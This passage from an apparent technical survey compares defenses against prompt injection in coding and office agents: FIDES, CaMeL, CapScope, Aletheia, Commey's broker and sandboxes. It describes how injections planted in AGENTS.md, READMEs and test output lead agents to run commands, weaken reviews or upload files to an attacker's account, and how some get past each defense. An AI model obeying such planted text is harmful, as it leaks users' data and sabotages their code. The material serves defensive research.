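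The model reads all the lines in its context together, and its next tool call could depend on any of them. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's reply the combined label of everything in its context. This is safe, but it causes label creep, in which data picks up restrictions from text that had no effect on it. Labels on individual lines would be more precise if the harness could assign them correctly, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of which parts of a context to label separately as an open problem.

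One way to reduce label creep is to estimate which text influenced a reply. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced it, then has the model write the reply again with only those messages in its context. Because the second reply is written without the other messages, the harness can safely leave out their labels.

*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs affected each tool call. On recorded sessions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A policy that blocked any consequential call with an untrusted label stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but a harness that relies on an estimate can miss the influence of untrusted text, which one with cautious labels can't, and an attacker would presumably look for text that the estimator misses.

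### FIDES hides text from the model

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that keeps untrusted text out of the context until the agent needs it. It works like this:

1. The harness labels each part of a tool's result as trusted or untrusted. In an email, for example, the date could be trusted and the body untrusted.
2. If a part would lower the level of the context, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
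3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what it contains.
4. If the model needs something from the text, such as a summary, it can send the variable to a separate model that has no tools. The harness stores the answer in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
5. The model can still open a variable and read it, but this lowers the context's level like any other read.
6. Before a consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels. It blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the choice to take it.

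The harness can also restrict the separate model's answer to "yes" or "no". A policy might then let the main model read the answer and keep its permissions, because hostile text can control only one bit. For example, a bug report could influence whether the agent looks at leap years, but it couldn't supply a command to run. Over twenty questions, hostile text could determine which of about a million combinations of answers the main model receives, but the main model would still write the questions.

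Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with 36 attacker goals. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show how many tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Set-up | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
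| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros come from the researchers' own review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with label checks, but Costa and colleagues judged that none were real attacks. Across the set-ups, they excluded cases where the policy had blocked or permitted the action, and cases where the injection changed only the wording of some text. Wording can matter a great deal for a coding agent, since GitInject showed that a planted file could make a reviewer leave a security flaw out of its review.

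Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four kinds of task from about 84% to 42%. With the checks, FIDES completed 50%. It did better with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which handled the variables better, and would probably do better still with current models.

The policy caused some of the failures by design, though. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. A coding agent also follows instructions from a file whenever it uses AGENTS.md.

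The tests didn't include any coding tasks, which would probably be harder. An agent can forward an email that it sees only as a variable name, but repairing a date parser requires reading the code. The separate model could read the parser and write the patch, but the patch would then be untrusted, and running the project's tests would execute it.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, introduced CaMeL, a system that builds on the Dual LLM pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans the work and uses tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text without any tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the Dual LLM pattern protects the plan but not the data in it. A hostile email can't add a step, but it can change the address that a planned message goes to.

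CaMeL's planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program in restricted Python, which a custom interpreter runs. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records before every tool call. For example, a policy can block a message if the recipient's address came from a stranger's email.

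With FIDES, the model chooses one step at a time and can react to what it has been allowed to read. CaMeL's planning model never reads the untrusted text, so the program it writes has to cover every situation in advance. This is easy if the task is to send three emails to a colleague, but much harder if the next step depends on why a test failed.

CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But Bouras and colleagues point out that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents, not coding agents.

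Later work suggests that planning becomes harder in less predictable settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks. About 40% of the branch conditions in the computer-use plans depended on what the agent would observe. Debugging is probably closer to these tasks than to sending emails. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies multi-agent systems, predicts that CaMeL will reduce task completion by less as models get better at planning and writing code.

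*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends writing the plan in a smaller language designed for security instead of restricted Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the ban on tools for the quarantined side. A sub-agent can read untrusted text and call tools, but reading the text lowers its level, so it can do less afterwards. It returns its result sealed and labelled, and the main agent keeps its level unless it opens the result. For the date-parsing bug, a sub-agent could study the copied-in library while the main agent stayed at level 2.

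The main agent would still need information from the sub-agent's result to write the fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a controlled exception called endorsement, in which a system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the developer could read a two-line finding about time zones and endorse it for this repair. This takes much less work than reviewing 400 files, but the developer could still approve a misleading finding.

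*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined how much the arrangement of agents can help without such exceptions. The labels blocked fewer useful actions when sensitive tool calls were assigned to particular agents, but even an ideal arrangement couldn't reliably prevent useful actions from being blocked.

### CapScope fixes permissions before the agent reads

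Bouras and colleagues also divide sensitive tools among agents, but their system, CapScope, doesn't label text. It assumes that any agent might read something hostile, and decides what each one may do before that happens. A session has four stages:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
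2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, which is the most that any agent may do during the task. The harness stores the ceiling outside the context, where the model can't change it.
3. When the main agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. The harness drops any that go beyond the ceiling.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

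Each permission, which Bouras and colleagues call a capability, is a pair (*e*, *φ*). The effect *e* is reading, writing or executing, and *φ* is a test of the request's details, such as whether a file lies inside a certain folder. A tool call with details *a* can go ahead only if the agent holds a capability for that effect and *φ*(*a*) is true. The main agent can pass on a capability (*e*, *φ*′) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, *φ*) for which

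*φ*′(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*) for every *a*

The new capability can't cover anything the old one didn't. Permission to edit a whole source folder can become permission to edit one file in it, but not the other way round.

In the date-parsing example, the ceiling might cover reading the project, editing its source folder and running its tests. One sub-agent, the runner, could run the tests but not edit files, while another, the patcher, could edit the parser. If the test output contained an instruction to change a file and the runner tried to follow it, the harness would block the edit, even though the task requires one. A single set of permissions for the whole task couldn't stop the runner from editing source files, because it has to include everything that any of the agents needs.

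Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted instructions in five places, such as the README and the test output. The instructions told the agent to run one of the project's own utilities or to write to a project file. Either action could be legitimate in other work, but neither was needed for the repair. All four set-ups used the same main agent, runner, patcher and verifier. Each combination of project, place and set-up was run three times, giving 300 runs, or 75 for each set-up.

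| Set-up | Injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. Tailoring permissions to the task helped somewhat, and CapScope, which also gives each agent its own permissions, helped most.

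An agent still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness blocked it in all but three of them. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the permission check, so the result should depend less on the choice of model than the result of an injection-resistance test would.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the main agent normally reads while inspecting the project. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways for an injection to get past CapScope. A sub-agent may receive broader permission than its job requires, such as write access to a whole folder when it only needs to change one file. Hostile text can also influence how the main agent describes a job, so that a sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. In both cases, the action must fall within the ceiling.

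CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the runner identified the correct edit, but the job never reached an agent that could make it. In the other three, the tests passed but the session timed out. The longer average time is partly due to agents repeating requests that the harness had refused. An interactive version could let the developer end those attempts or approve a missing permission, but the evaluation ran without human involvement.

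These results come from one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, on five simple repairs. If the 75 runs were independent, 3 successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the runs reused the same tasks and attacks. A large refactoring would need many more permissions, which would be harder to predict from file names and would leave more room for misuse. Contributors also choose the file names, and Bouras and colleagues didn't test whether a hostile name could influence the initial prediction.

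CapScope has two other important gaps. It doesn't protect secrets, partly because search commands can read files outside the folders an agent is supposed to read. It also checks only the command that starts a program, so it would let the runner start tests that contain data-stealing code.

### Does an instruction file request more than the task needs?

A tool could check AGENTS.md before an agent loads it. Aletheia, from Shi and colleagues, tests whether the permissions requested in an instruction file are necessary for a particular task. A language model first translates these requests into a list of separate permissions. For example, if an instruction in the file is to upload an archive before starting work, the list contains permission to read the archive, run the upload program and connect to the destination.

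Aletheia then runs the agent on the task in a sandbox that grants the whole list. It repeats the run once for each permission, with only that permission removed. Every run starts with the same copy of the project and the same instruction file. A file that requests *n* permissions therefore needs *n* + 1 runs.

Let *C* be the full sandbox and *C*⁻ᵖ the sandbox without permission *p*. Write *A*(*C*) for everything that an agent can do in sandbox *C*. Aletheia counts *p* as unnecessary if both of these hold:

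- the project passes the task's tests after the run in *C* and after the run in *C*⁻ᵖ
- *A*(*C*⁻ᵖ) is strictly smaller than *A*(*C*)

The second condition matters because permissions can overlap. Removing permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder. If Aletheia finds any unnecessary permission, it flags the file as suspicious.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on the 314 malicious instruction files from Liu and colleagues' study and on 85 harmless ones. It flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of the harmless ones (3.5%). On the harmless files, a check took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost about $0.22. For the date-parsing library, where at most two pulls a month change the instruction file, checks would cost at most about $0.44 a month.

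Every test used GPT-5.5 and the same task, renaming one function. Renaming a function doesn't require permission to publish a release, but another task might, so a flag doesn't prove malice. If one instruction file in 1,000 were malicious, there would be about 35 false alarms for each real attack.

A more basic weakness of the method is that it would miss attacks that need no extra permission. An agent that fixes code must already be able to edit source files, so an instruction to weaken a login check in one of those files would leave *A*(*C*) unchanged, and Aletheia would not flag it. The same is true of an instruction to leave a security flaw out of a review.

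### Permissions for names and permissions for objects

Permissions usually refer to files by name, but a name can lead to a different file from the one the developer expects. The approval boxes that Wiz tested had this problem because they showed the name of a link instead of the file it pointed to. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many flaws in coding agents have the same cause: a tool checks a file name, a command or a folder, and a later step turns it into something the check didn't consider.

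Commey's design puts the agent in a sandbox from which it can't open project files, start programs or use the network directly. It has to send each request to a separate program called a broker. The broker works out which file, program or address the request really refers to, applies the policy to that object, and checks that the request still refers to the same object when carrying it out. If the request needs approval, the developer sees the real target. The approval covers one use of that object, expires after ten minutes, and becomes invalid if the name in the request starts to refer to a different object.

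Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against this design and some simpler ones, assuming the attacker already controlled the agent completely. The last two columns show how much ordinary work each design allowed.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Held for approval | Single operations completed | Longer workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 74 of 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
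| A list of allowed tools | 66 of 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| The list plus a sandbox for commands | 56 of 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Commey's broker and sandboxes | 2 of 74 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

If the developer approved everything the broker held, up to 16 attacks could succeed. The broker shows the developer more accurate information than the approval boxes in the Wiz tests did, but Commey didn't test whether people make better decisions with it.

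The failed workflows are a serious limitation. Programs under the broker can't start other programs, which many build tools need to do. But the broker adds only about 4 milliseconds to a request, far less than a model takes to reply.

While building the test suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in his own system, seven of which were mismatches between names and objects. In one, an approval remained valid after the file behind the approved name changed. He fixed all eight, but they show how easily even someone looking for such mismatches can miss them. The prototype runs only on macOS, and the evaluation used one small Python project and attacks that Commey scripted himself.

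### Sandboxes don't depend on what the agent has read

A sandbox works without labels because the operating system enforces its limits whatever text is in the agent's context. Those limits also apply to programs the agent starts, so they can restrict hostile tests that CapScope would let run. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code allows reading, limits writing to the project folder, and blocks the network unless the user permits it.

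If the date-parsing tests contained code to steal a password, that code might read the password but couldn't send it over a blocked network. Keeping the password out of the sandbox would be safer. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's login details stay on the real computer, and the virtual machine can access only the folders the user selects. The user can also make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletion.

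A sandbox's security depends partly on which program can lift its limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs in it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless approval could lead this process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such process, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely, so Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside it.

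A sandbox also can't protect the project folder from an agent that has to edit it. Hostile text could still lead the agent to put a bad line in the date parser. The attack can then escape the sandbox when the developer runs the code, or when an editor automatically starts something the agent wrote. In Commey's tests, all eight attacks of this kind succeeded against the ordinary command sandbox. His broker blocked or held all eight, but it relied on a list of files that other tools are known to run. He concedes that no such rule can be used to judge an edited test, so somebody has to review it.

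### What does an approved address allow?

Most coding work needs some network access, so sandboxes often have a list of approved addresses. Anthropic describes an incident in which files left a user's computer even though Cowork's list worked as intended. The list had to include the address of Anthropic's service, because Cowork can't run without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files to that address, but into an account that the attacker controlled. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

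Anthropic had treated the list as a set of addresses that were safe to contact. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a capability grant, because approving an address makes every function at that address available. The address that Cowork used to reach the model also accepted files for any Anthropic account.

The fix was to check whose account a request would use. A filter inside the virtual machine now lets through only requests that carry the temporary credential Cowork issued for that session. The filter has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or another program.

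The date-parsing developer would face the same issue with GitHub. The agent may need GitHub's address to pull changes, but GitHub also lets people create repositories, upload files and post comments. An attacker who planted login details for another GitHub account could try to get the agent to use those functions. The developer could reduce this risk by pulling the changes before the session and then blocking the network, or by using a filter that permits only downloads.

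Checking the account doesn't help if the permitted action is public. An agent that may comment on pull requests under the developer's own account could post a secret where anyone can read it. The two attacks that got past Commey's broker similarly disguised a secret and sent it to an approved address. He suggests that no agent should have both sensitive data and a way to send it out. For the date-parsing library, one agent could read the private files but have no network access, and another could post comments but have no access to those files.
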